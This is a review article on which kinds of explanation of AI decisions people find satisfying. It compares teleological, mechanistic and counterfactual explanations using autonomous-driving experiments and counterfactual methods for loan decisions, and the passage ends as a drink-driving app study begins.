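# Teleological, Mechanistic and Counterfactual Explanations of AI Decisions: Which People Find Satisfying, and Why

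## What are teleological, mechanistic and counterfactual explanations?

An explanation of an AI decision is an answer to why a machine did what it did, such as why a program turned down a loan, why a classifier labelled a photograph "spider", or why a driverless car stopped. Researchers in the field of explainable AI (XAI) generate such explanations and test them on people. A *teleological* explanation cites a purpose, goal or intention. A *mechanistic* explanation cites what came before the decision and caused it. A *counterfactual* explanation describes how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different.

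A driverless car approaches a corner where a building blocks the view. It slows down and turns right. Two pedestrians are at the crossing just beyond, and the car stops. This is one of fourteen scenes that Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) animated for an experiment on how people explain driving, reported in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. The stop has at least five explanations, which can all be true at once.

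| Kind | What it cites | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | A purpose | It stopped to let the pedestrians cross. |
| Mechanistic (surroundings) | An earlier event on the road | It stopped because pedestrians were on the crossing. |
| Mechanistic (inner workings) | The machine's computations | It stopped because its software classed two shapes as pedestrians and scored braking above driving on. |
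| Counterfactual (changed cause) | A different situation | Had there been no pedestrians, it would not have stopped. |
| Counterfactual (changed action) | A different action and its result | Had it not stopped, it would have hit them. |

"The car turned right and came to a halt before the crossing" is a description, so it doesn't belong in this table. Someone who asks why the car stopped has already seen that much. Gyevnar and colleagues give a clearer example, "the car stopped because it ground to a halt", which has the grammar of an explanation, but its second half only repeats the first. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology for computer scientists, quotes the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. A restatement provides no such information, so the listener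 still can't tell whether the car would stop at an empty crossing or for a dog.

Even when Gyevnar and colleagues asked participants only to describe what the car did, 138 of the 361 answers contained phrases suggesting a purpose, such as "to let" or "in order to". The count is generous, since it also included "need to" and "have to", and "waited for the pedestrians to cross" can be a plain description. Still, researchers who want a purely descriptive baseline cannot rely on volunteers to provide one.

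### Causes on the road and causes in the computer

A mechanistic explanation of why the car stopped can cite a cause in its surroundings, such as the pedestrians, or describe its inner workings. In one common design, a detection program assigns two patches of the camera image a high probability of being people, a planning program predicts where they will walk and scores the paths open to the car, and a controller applies the brakes. Both explanations describe links in the same causal chain, but they are useful for different purposes. If the same car drove straight through the same crossing the next day with two people on it, the surroundings would not have changed, so only an account of the inner workings could explain the difference.

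Psychologists often have something like the inner sense in mind. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, say a mechanistic explanation appeals to parts or processes, while a functional one, their term for teleological, appeals to functions or goals. They told everyone in their experiment about invented things such as the narp, a plant whose speckled pattern comes from a gene called XP2 and attracts butterflies that help with pollination. Either fact can explain the speckles. People who explained a feature by its function were more likely to expect further properties of that feature in other species or objects where it served the same function. The corresponding link for mechanisms was weaker. So the kind of explanation a person settles on can affect what they expect, even when it adds no facts. Someone who thinks of the car as protecting people might expect it to stop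 for a fallen cyclist, while someone who thinks only of pedestrians on a crossing might not.

Experiments on machines often test only causes in the machine's surroundings. Gyevnar and colleagues obtained their mechanistic explanations by asking how the car "was influenced in the scenario". A second group of participants then rated how far each explanation concerned the other road users and how far it concerned the road layout or traffic laws, but no item covered sensors or software. A high rating for a mechanistic explanation in that experiment therefore does not show whether people like explanations that describe a planning program. The same caution applies to many studies that compare counterfactuals with "causal explanations", where the term means a plain "because" statement. In Celar and Byrne's experiment, which Gyevnar and colleagues summarise, a program judged whether drivers were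 over the alcohol limit, and the cause given was the number of drinks.

Feature attribution falls between the two senses. It scores how much each input contributed to a model's output, so the explanation is about the inputs, but the scores come from inside the model.

### Two counterfactuals about one stop

Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish two forms of counterfactual explanation, and a car that stops for pedestrians illustrates both. "Had there been no pedestrians, it would not have stopped" removes the cause and describes what the car would have done. Algorithms for generating counterfactuals usually produce this form. "Had it not stopped, it would have hit them" keeps the pedestrians and removes the stop. Because that result would have been terrible, the listener infers that the car stopped to avoid it. Gyevnar and colleagues regard the first form as having no teleological content and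 the second as a way of expressing the car's reason as a counterfactual.

However, that inference assumes that the car stops for reasons. The second sentence concerns only what lay ahead of the car, not what happened inside it, so it would be just as true if the brakes had jammed by accident.

People also mix the two forms. Gyevnar and colleagues asked participants for the first form, changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently. Some participants changed the car's action instead. One wrote that the car at the crossing "could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking". So at least some of the "counterfactual" explanations rated in that experiment hint at a purpose.

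### Counterfactual explanations and contrastive questions

Both counterfactual forms differ from a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this instead of that?", although many writers use the words interchangeably. Philosophers call the "that" the foil. In Miller's usage, a counterfactual is a hypothetical case in which the cause did not occur (no pedestrians), while a foil is an outcome that someone expected and did not get (the car rolls slowly over the crossing). The second counterfactual form blurs this distinction, since "had it not stopped" starts from a foil and then describes what would have followed.

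Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. If someone asks why the car stopped instead of rolling slowly through, "because a building blocked its view" is a poor answer, since the blocked view would have slowed the car in either case. A better answer is "because there were pedestrians". Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) builds on this requirement, the "difference condition", which says that a contrastive answer must cite a difference between what happened and the foil. Giving one complete explanation of stopping and another of rolling through would not be enough, because the listener would still have to find the difference. The foil also allows a shorter explanation. To explain why a picture shows a beetle instead of a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes.

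Miller holds that nearly all why-questions have a foil, an alternative that may be stated or implied. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he cites, think that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. Either way, the contrast is part of the question, and the answer can be a purpose, a cause or a counterfactual. In the driving experiment, Gyevnar and colleagues used "contrastive" as the plain-language name for counterfactual explanations when they instructed their raters, but their teleological prompt was also contrastive, because it asked why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal". People who answered it therefore had a foil to work with as well as a purpose.

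### Where the kinds overlap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the counterfactual theory of causation chiefly to Lewis. On this theory, calling the pedestrians a cause of the stop means, roughly, that the car would not have stopped without them. The simple version fails when there is a backup cause. If a light was about to turn red, the car would have stopped without the pedestrians, yet they still caused the stop. Apart from such cases, "because there were pedestrians" and "had there been no pedestrians" usually convey much the same fact, so any difference in how people rate them has to come from something else, such as the wording or what it prompts the listener to imagine.

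Purposes overlap with mechanisms too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) illustrates this with a person trying to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the *physical stance* uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but Dennett called it "a pointless and herculean labor", so people keep it for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). Someone taking the *design stance* uses the program and assumes that each part does its job. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the computer as having goals, such as checkmate, and information about the board, then works out the most rational move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

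A person can adopt the intentional stance without believing that the computer really has beliefs. Dennett considers the choice of stance pragmatic, and the same person can switch between stances, treating the computer as an agent when playing against it, as a design when programming it and as a physical object when repairing it. However, predictions from the intentional stance fail whenever the computer does not make the rational move.

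"It stopped to let the pedestrians cross" is an explanation from the intentional stance. But the design stance also involves purposes, because it depends on what each part is for, and Dennett calls the notion of function "purpose-relative or teleological". Calling a component a pedestrian detector states its purpose. An account of the car's inner workings will normally use many such names, and only a physical description, in terms of voltages and brake fluid, would avoid them.

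Ordinary speakers often mix these kinds of explanation. Of the 986 explanations that raters assessed for Gyevnar and colleagues, 719 (73%) contained at least two kinds, if a purpose or mechanism counts as present when its average rating is at or above the midpoint of the scale. Experiments that use people's own words therefore compare mixtures, each containing more of one kind than another.

### Satisfaction, trust, prediction and reliance

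Researchers mostly judge explanations by asking people what they think of them. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. On their scale people mark from 1 to 5 how far they agree with eight statements:

- From the explanation, they understand how the system works.
- The explanation is satisfying.
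- It has sufficient detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells them how to use the system.
- It is useful to their goals.
- It shows them how accurate the system is.
- It lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish satisfaction, which is the judgment of someone who has worked with the system, from an explanation's "goodness", which independent researchers judge with a checklist. Their first evidence for the satisfaction scale was modest. Its items were consistent with each other (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect consistency). Eight volunteers gave good explanations of things like cruise control an average total of 42.75 and deliberately poor ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was only marginally significant.

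The word "feel" is important in the definition. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the age at which someone should claim US Social Security benefits, then tested them on new cases. After each practice case, a third of them received an informative explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third received a "placebic" explanation, which restated something they already knew, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest received none. On the test, the informative group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, the group without explanations by 2.87, and the placebic group by 3.05. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Not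 All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), also found a difference in performance but not in ratings.

The placebic sentence is close to a teleological explanation because it names the goal, the largest payout. A purpose explains something only to a listener who did not already know it, so a passenger may learn as little from "it stopped for safety" as from "filing at 70 produces the most benefits".

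Shymanski and colleagues also found that people who did better on the test thought the explanations had helped them more, whichever kind they had received. A rating can therefore partly reflect how well the rater did on the test. Ratings can still show which explanation people would choose to hear, which matters if people won't use a machine whose explanations they dislike.

Trust items, by contrast, are about the machine. The trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend covers confidence in the tool, its predictability, reliability and speed, how safe people feel relying on it, their wariness of it, whether it outperforms a novice, and whether they like using it for decisions. They warn that the scale assumes considerable experience with the system and does not suit the moment just after an explanation, which is the only moment many experiments have for measuring trust. In the driving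 experiment, the single "trust" item was whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the car. This is the last item of the *satisfaction* scale, adapted to refer to a car. A high score therefore means that people found the explanation useful for deciding about trust, not that they trusted the car.

Prediction accuracy can be measured without self-report. The experimenter shows people a new case, such as a pedestrian waiting on the kerb, asks what the car will do and counts the right answers. Hoffman and colleagues sensibly advise including unusual cases as well as typical ones, because anyone who has driven can guess that a car stops for people on a crossing. For the same reason, the test needs a comparison group that saw no explanations. Asking people to rate the trust-scale statement "the outputs of the tool are very predictable" is not a substitute for this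 test. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that people's impressions of explanations do not necessarily match the objective benefit.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is what people do with a machine's advice, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. How often people agree with a system doesn't measure whether they can tell correct advice from incorrect. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, someone who accepts everything will be right 90 times without showing any ability to spot the ten errors. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and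 ended with 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which had novices as participants. Appropriate reliance can be measured only when people have a decision to make, so it can't be measured in people who are just watching an animated car from above.

An explanation could score perfectly on all four measures and still be false. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation correctly reports what produced the decision, from being understandable or useful, and treats it as a quality that a readable and persuasive explanation can lack. For example, "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross" could satisfy a passenger and correctly predict the car's next hundred stops even if nothing in the software represents letting people cross.

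## Which kind do people rate highest when all three are compared?

The driving experiment by Gyevnar and colleagues compares the three kinds most directly. Explanations that people wrote for a mechanistic prompt and for a teleological prompt got almost identical ratings, slightly higher than those written for a counterfactual prompt. Explanations that seemed to mention a purpose also got higher ratings, but that finding comes from a different analysis and needs more careful interpretation, because the researchers did not control how much purpose each explanation contained.

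### How the experiment worked

The first study collected explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues recruited 54 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and showed each of them seven of the 14 animated scenes. The clips lasted 5 to 15 seconds and showed the road from above, with one car in blue. In one scene the blue car brakes hard as a ball rolls out from behind a truck and a child appears. In others it overtakes a slow car whose driver is probably looking for a parking space, or slows down for a sharp bend. The participants learned where the blue car was heading and then followed four instructions, in any order they liked:

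- **Descriptive:** "Describe the actions of the blue car."
- **Teleological:** Explain "why the blue car took these actions over different actions", given its goal.
- **Mechanistic:** Explain "how the blue car was influenced in the scenario".
- **Counterfactual:** Say what could be changed in the scene to make the blue car act differently.

The counterfactual instruction included a note that the new actions need not be the best ones. Half the writers read that the blue car was a "self-driving car" and half that it was a "car". This difference in wording had no detectable effect on the ratings their explanations later got.

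After removing unusable answers such as "I don't know", the researchers had 1,347 left. They set aside the descriptions because they had not asked writers to give causes in them. That left 986 explanations, roughly 350 teleological, 339 mechanistic and 297 counterfactual. There were fewer counterfactual explanations because some writers could not think of a change that would make the car act differently, especially when it was slowing for the bend or dropping back to merge behind a truck.

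For the second study, Gyevnar and colleagues recruited 382 other people to rate these explanations. Each rater first took a short lesson on the kinds of explanation and on what a cause is, with a test at the end. They then watched one scene, this time without learning where the blue car was going, and rated 13 explanations of it. To describe an explanation's content, raters marked from 1 to 5 how much it targeted the "goal(s), desire(s), or intention(s)" of the blue car, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned and said whether it was counterfactual. To judge its merit, they marked how far they agreed that it had sufficient detail, was satisfying, seemed complete, and let them judge when to trust the car.

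After excluding 26 raters who failed attention checks, Gyevnar and colleagues reported 356 raters in their 2024 preprint. Five to seven people rated each explanation. With 13 explanations each, 356 people would produce 4,628 sets of ratings, but the final paper has 5,222. The preprint and the final paper give the same main estimates.

Ratings for detail, satisfaction and completeness had correlations above .8 with one another, so the researchers averaged them into one "quality" score. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment cannot distinguish explanations that satisfy people from those that merely look thorough. Trust was a little more distinct, with correlations of about .64 with the other three.

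### Purposes and mechanisms tied

Gyevnar and colleagues compared the prompts using a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for some raters being more generous, some scenes being easier to explain and some explanations being better written. The slope, β, estimates how much higher the ratings were for a given prompt than for the counterfactual prompt, which is the baseline. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

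| Prompt | Quality, compared with counterfactual | Trust, compared with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | +.10 (.05 to .14) | +.04 (.01 to .08) |
| Teleological | +.09 (.05 to .13) | +.04 (−.01 to .09) |

Both advantages in quality are statistically clear. The paper does not state the units, but both advantages are small on any natural reading of them. The differences in trust are even smaller, and the interval for teleological explanations includes zero. The researchers call the evidence on trust weak.

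Individual explanations varied far more than this. For the pedestrian crossing scene, the printed examples from the teleological prompt range in quality from 2.06 ("It just followed the directions") to 4.8, for an answer about obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe. The mechanistic examples range from 2 ("It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing") to 4.78. A designer should therefore choose a careful mechanistic explanation over a careless teleological one.

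The order of the prompts was fairly stable across the scenes. When the researchers simplified their model so that the prompt had the same effect in all 14 scenes, it fitted the data no worse. The scenes ranged from emergencies to impatience behind a slow driver, so the result probably doesn't depend on one kind of driving.

The table gives no evidence that people prefer teleological explanations to mechanistic ones. The mechanistic estimate is slightly higher, though the intervals overlap almost completely. The paper's abstract accurately claims only that teleological explanations do better than counterfactual ones, but its discussion calls teleological explanations "most preferred by people". Only the other analysis, of what the raters noticed, could support that claim.

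### Explanations that mentioned a purpose did better

Gyevnar and colleagues kept the prompt in the model and added four features that raters had noticed in the explanations: perceived purpose, references to other road users, references to the road or the law, and the number of causes. All four went with higher quality and trust ratings, and purpose was the best predictor of both. Perceived purpose and the teleological prompt each had an effect on quality when the model controlled for the other. Perceived purpose went with higher ratings even in explanations from the mechanistic and counterfactual prompts, and the researchers found no sign that the link was stronger under one prompt than another.

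They confirmed the ranking with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for how badly a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for every extra predictor. Lower scores are better. The researchers removed one predictor at a time to see how much the fit suffered:

| Predictor removed | AIC for quality | AIC for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 14,262 | 14,712 |
| Road layout or traffic laws | 14,139 | 14,633 |
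| Other road users | 14,108 | 14,577 |

Each model leaves out one predictor, so the penalty is the same for all of them and their scores differ only in fit. The models without purpose fit worst, by 123 points for quality and 79 for trust. Both gaps are well above the ten points that statisticians usually treat as strong evidence.

However, the AIC gap doesn't show that purpose has a large advantage, because AIC gaps grow with the amount of data. With about 5,000 sets of ratings, a modest advantage is enough to produce a gap this big. The correlations in Gyevnar and colleagues' preprint suggest that the advantage is modest. Taken alone, purpose and references to the road or the law correlated about equally with the three quality items (.31 to .32 for purpose, .31 to .33 for the road or the law). Purpose is the stronger predictor only when all the predictors are in the model together, partly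 because it overlaps less with the others. A simple regression calculated from these correlations, ignoring that each rater judged several explanations, gives purpose a weight of about .25 and the road or the law about .22.

The comparison was also slightly biased against mechanistic explanations. The researchers had split mechanistic content into two questions, one about other road users and one about the road and the law, so removing either one left the other to partly make up for it, whereas removing purpose left no teleological content. A fairer test would have removed both mechanistic questions at once, but neither version of the paper reports such a test.

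Explanations that gave a purpose tended to be rated higher, yet the teleological prompt did no better than the mechanistic one. Raters found more purpose in the answers to the teleological prompt but fewer references to other road users, which also tended to go with higher ratings. Plausibly, these two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, the best explanation of the stop would mention both the traffic and the car's goal, as in "it stopped because pedestrians were on the crossing, to let them cross".

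### Problems with the comparison

The counterfactual prompt is the weakest part of the design. Gyevnar and colleagues asked for changes to the scene, not the reasons for the car's actions, yet the raters had to judge each answer as an "explanation of why the self-driving car behaved as it did". Someone who writes "take away the truck" has followed the instruction but will still look like a poor explainer. The best-rated counterfactual example for the crossing scene, which scored 4.33, reads like an explanation because it says that without pedestrians the car could have sped up at once instead of stopping. An example that scored 3 says only that the car could have gone faster and not waited, which might have caused an accident.

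The researchers chose this wording deliberately because they expected people who see the car as an agent to be dissatisfied with counterfactuals that only remove a cause. This is a fair way to test their hypothesis, but it means that the low ratings have two possible causes: the lack of a purpose, and the mismatch between what the writers had to do and what the raters had to judge. This mismatch didn't arise in experiments like Celar and Byrne's, where counterfactuals did better than causal explanations, because the researchers wrote the counterfactuals themselves and attached each one to a decision.

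Gyevnar and colleagues checked whether people had made less effort with some prompts. They estimated effort from the length and grammatical complexity of each answer, added these measures to the model, and found that the mechanistic and teleological prompts kept their advantage every time. They also read the answers and judged them to be of high quality. These checks address differences in effort, but a writer can work hard at describing changes to a scene without explaining anything.

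Length can't account for the result. Counterfactual answers were the longest, at 24.61 words on average, and had the most complicated grammar, which the researchers attributed to "if … then" sentences. Longer and more complex explanations got higher ratings, so counterfactuals were rated lower despite their length. Extra words raised their ratings less than they did for the other two kinds, perhaps because the extra words in a counterfactual describe an imaginary road, while in the other kinds they tell the rater more about the real one.

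The finding about purposes has a different problem, which is that the same person judged both how much purpose an explanation contained and how good it was, a few questions apart. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. The model corrects for raters who give high ratings in general, but not for a rater's liking for a particular explanation. The lesson at the start may have made this worse, since people who have just learned to look for goals might start to think that a good explanation includes them.

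Some evidence suggests that raters did not simply give high marks for everything to the explanations they liked. If they had, their scores for purpose and for other road users would have risen together, but in the preprint those two scores correlate at only .06. Raters also found more purpose where the researchers had asked writers for it, so they were responding to the text. A satisfying explanation could still have made the car seem more purposeful.

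Mixing also complicates the comparison, since 73% of the explanations combined more than one kind. The best-rated mechanistic example for the crossing scene says that two waiting pedestrians influenced the car and that it came to a complete stop "allowing them to cross", which effectively gives a purpose. The researchers reply that they don't need unmixed explanations, because purposes went with better ratings whatever else an explanation contained, and because unmixed explanations would be unlike the ones people really give. A passenger might say "it saw them and stopped to let them cross" without separating the cause from the purpose.

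The reply is enough to support the claim that adding a purpose helps, but not the claim that people would choose an explanation that gives only a purpose over one that gives only a cause, because few raters were given that choice.

Explanations that gave a purpose may also have told raters more that was new to them, because the writers knew where the blue car was heading and the raters did not. In one scene, the car cuts between others on a highway to reach an exit. An explanation that it did so to leave the highway tells raters something the clip may not have made obvious, but raters who already knew the destination might have found it uninformative. Gyevnar and colleagues accept that preferences could vary with how easy a goal is to infer. They also point out that all their participants were from the United States and that nearly everyone understands driving. In less familiar settings,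 such as a warehouse or a computer network, people might prefer a different kind of explanation.

### Other driving experiments

An older British experiment also found mechanistic explanations ahead of counterfactual ones. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, divided 101 people into four groups and asked them to imagine being passengers in a driverless car. All four groups saw the same sequences of still pictures, in which the car turned left or merged into a lane, but each group saw a different type of explanation in the captions, which the researchers had written by hand from a template. Participants then rated the explanations on seven statements, covering qualities including satisfaction, detail and completeness, and took a 30-question quiz about new scenes without captions.

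| Group | What the caption said | Nearest kind | Average rating (1 to 5) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | We did this because of that event and this rule | Mechanistic | 3.83 | 17.8 |
| Why not | We couldn't do that because of this event or rule | Mechanistic, with a foil | 3.34 | 20.2 |
| What if | If we do that, this will happen | Counterfactual (changed action) | 3.25 | 15.5 |
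| What | We are doing this | Description | 2.83 | 16.1 |

The "why" captions were rated significantly higher than each of the others, though the difference from "why not" was barely significant (p = .048). They beat the "what if" captions by more than half a point on a five-point scale. This agrees with the driving experiment by Gyevnar and colleagues. The counterfactuals here were rated lower even though they changed the car's action, which hints at a reason. But the captions also differed in how much information they gave. A "why" caption gave an event and usually a rule, while a "what if" caption gave only an outcome, and people in that group complained of limited information. The experiment can't show whether they disliked counterfactuals or just the lack of information.

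The quiz had a different result. People who had read "why not" captions did best overall, and particularly well at saying which road user had broken a rule. This may be because of how the captions were written. Omeiza had made the cars keep to the right, invented some road signs and given certain vehicles priority, so that British drivers could not rely on what they knew. The "why not" template for near misses and collisions called for an emphatic statement of the relevant rule, which people needed for the quiz. Across all participants, those who rated their explanations highly did not do significantly better in the quiz (a rank correlation of .19, p = .051).

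None of the captions made people trust driverless cars more. Most of the trust ratings were lower at the end of the session than at the start, and the groups did not differ significantly. Some participants wrote that they now understood the car's rules but were worried about other people's driving. In *Why Not Explain?*, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues also reported on 101 participants and reached the same conclusion, that explanations with causes improved understanding but did not directly improve trust.

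This experiment had no separate group for teleological explanations. However, Omeiza's example of a "what" caption, which should state an action without any reason, is teleological: "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle". If many of the "what" captions were like this, the explanations people rated lowest included teleological ones. Judging by the template, most were probably plain descriptions, in which case the low ratings don't show how people rate teleological explanations.

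Two experiments from 2025 help in judging how much the kind of explanation matters, because they varied the manner of an explanation and kept its kind more or less fixed. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed 270 people videos of a car following another, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw one situation three times: with a bare statement of what the car was doing, with a neutral explanation that added the reason, and with the same explanation in soothing language.

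Satisfaction hardly differed between the three (p = .761), so adding a reason did not make people more satisfied than a bare statement did. This conflicts with the British result, where bare statements came last. The conflict may be because Jin and colleagues analysed each person's three ratings as if they had come from three different people, which usually makes differences within a person harder to detect. Even so, the same analysis did detect effects of style on trust, perceived risk and emotion. The neutral explanation lowered perceived risk by .25 points and the soothing one by .34. The situation did affect satisfaction, which was higher when the car braked in an emergency (by .31 points) or changed lanes (by .24) than when it followed another car. These differences are at least as large as the gap between prompts in the American experiment, if that gap is in scale points.

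Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car explained its actions aloud, and all the explanations were mechanistic, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". Each person took three rides of about four minutes. On one ride the explanations were vague, with "vehicle" for anything on wheels and "road users" for pedestrians. On the other two they were specific, but the researchers had introduced mistakes into what the car appeared to detect, such as taking a car for a van. These mistakes made 1 of the 22 explanations wrong on one ride and 12 of the 24 wrong on the other, but never affected the driving.

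| Ride | Felt safe (1 to 7) | Felt anxious (1 to 7) | Wanted to take over (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Vague explanations made people feel no safer than specific ones that were nearly always right. Frequent mistakes lowered people's sense of safety by about one point and raised their anxiety by more than one, although the car drove properly throughout. Omeiza and colleagues did not measure satisfaction, so these figures can't be compared directly with the others. They do suggest a limit to what the experiment with 986 explanations can tell a designer, because its explanations came from people who could see what was in the scene. A car that generates its own explanations will sometimes misidentify what is there. "Stopping for safety" would not reveal the mistake, but a passenger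 who can see the cyclist will notice when a mechanistic explanation names the wrong thing.

### The public dataset and later work

Gyevnar and colleagues released their explanations and ratings as the Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions dataset, or HEADD. The web page *repositories & dataset* describes an earlier release with 1,308 explanations, 947 of them rated. That release included videos, road maps and machine-readable descriptions of the 14 scenes, so other researchers can show new participants the same events. The data also include answers, left out of the original analysis, that raters gave before reading any explanations. They said how much an explanation would help them and why they might want one, for instance to know what the car would do next, or what it would have done if something had been different. Researchers could use those answers to test whether people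 who want to know about alternatives rate counterfactual explanations higher.

HEADD would also allow a better test of the finding about purposes. Each explanation has at least five raters, so a researcher could use some raters' purpose scores to predict the other raters' quality scores. A single rater's enthusiasm could not be the cause of any link that remained. If the link became much weaker, the advantage of purposes would look more like the result of raters' habit of marking generously.

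Neither such a reanalysis nor a replication seems to have appeared. As of 8 April 2026, almost a year after publication, the publisher's page for the paper by Gyevnar and colleagues listed three citations. The finding that purposes predict quality best therefore still rests on one set of raters and 14 short animations.

Later driving research uses the same measures but does not repeat the comparison. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) tests a system that generates explanations for ten driving scenes. Evaluators score the explanations for satisfaction, completeness, detail and trustworthiness, as in the earlier experiment, and also for correctness against an expert's account. They then take an objective test, which the original experiment lacked, by trying to predict the car's goal and next action. In one condition, they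 see no explanation.

*NARRATE* (2026) collects explanations that experienced drivers in Australia gave during and after real drives. A driver who has just braked can report what she saw and what she was trying to do, whereas the people who wrote the HEADD explanations were guessing at the reasons of an animated car that had none. Raters could compare the purposes and causes in the drivers' reports, each of which explains an actual decision.

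## When do people prefer counterfactual explanations to causal ones?

Counterfactuals did worse than mechanistic explanations in the driving experiments, but they have done better in some experiments on simpler programs that sort cases into two groups, such as loans to approve or refuse, or drivers over or under the alcohol limit. Such experiments usually compare a counterfactual with a "causal explanation", meaning a "because" statement about one of the program's inputs.

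Even with these programs, people don't consistently prefer counterfactuals. They rated them clearly higher in two experiments and slightly higher in a third, but not reliably higher when the program gave wrong answers.

### How a program finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to tell people something useful about an automated decision without explaining the model behind it. A program searches for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different result. In symbols, it looks for the x′ that solves:

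min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- **x** is the person's actual data, such as her income and the loan she asked for.
- **x′** is the altered data that the program is looking for.
- **f** is the trained model, which turns data into a score and stays fixed during the search.
- **y′** is the target score, such as the lowest one that gets a loan.
- **d(x, x′)** is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
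- **λ** is the weight on missing the target.

The squared term shrinks as the altered data's score approaches the target, and the distance grows with every change. Leaving the data unchanged keeps the distance at zero but misses the target. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for a given λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then adding up the results. The MAD for income is the median of the gaps between each applicant's income and the median income. A change of £5,000 therefore counts for less where incomes vary widely.

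Suppose a bank uses this invented formula, with income and loan in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.50:

score = 0.30 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × loan + 0.02 × years in current job

An applicant earns £40,000, asks for £20,000 and has two years in her job. She scores 0.34, so the bank refuses. Three single changes would each have made up the missing 0.16:

| Change | Size | MAD | Distance |
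|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for £12,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 | 1.0 |
| Earn £56,000 | £16,000 | £10,000 | 1.6 |
| Have ten years in the job | 8 years | 4 years | 2.0 |

The smaller loan is the nearest counterfactual. Combining two changes is no better, since asking for £4,000 less and earning £8,000 more would also reach 0.50, but at a distance of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. So the explanation is "if you had asked for £12,000, the bank would have approved your loan". The search approaches this answer as λ increases. At λ = 10, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best x′ is her original application. At λ = 100, the program finds a loan of about £13,560, which scores 0.47, and at λ = 1,000, one of about £12,160, which scores 0.497.

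The same applicant would get a different explanation if the program measured distance differently. If it added up squared changes and ignored the MADs, the answer would be to earn £1,780 more, borrow £3,560 less and stay in the job 3.6 years longer. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones, so the program would change every feature a little. Wachter and colleagues chose unsquared changes because doing so tends to leave most features alone, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

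Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam (LSAT) score. When they used plain squared distances, the changes that would have given a student an average prediction included earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. When they instead scaled changes in each feature by its median absolute deviation, the earlier grades stayed the same and the explanations became short, such as "if your LSAT was 34.0". For the two black students among the five examples, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white. This reveals that the model uses race, but neither student could act on it. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals, which the program can find by starting the search from different random points.

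They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race out doesn't prove that race was irrelevant. The method also doesn't take into account what causes what. In the loan example, it treats income and years in the job as independent, although people who stay in a job often get pay rises. A small change can also be meaningless. Much the same search, applied to photographs, finds alterations that people can barely see but that make a classifier give a completely different label.

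Few developers of counterfactual methods have checked whether people like the explanations they produce. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which found that only 21% included user tests of any kind.

### The drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues ran such a test with 127 people recruited online. They tried a simulated app called SafeLimit, which calculated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five facts about the person: units of alcohol, body weight, sex, time spent drinking, and whether they had a full stomach.

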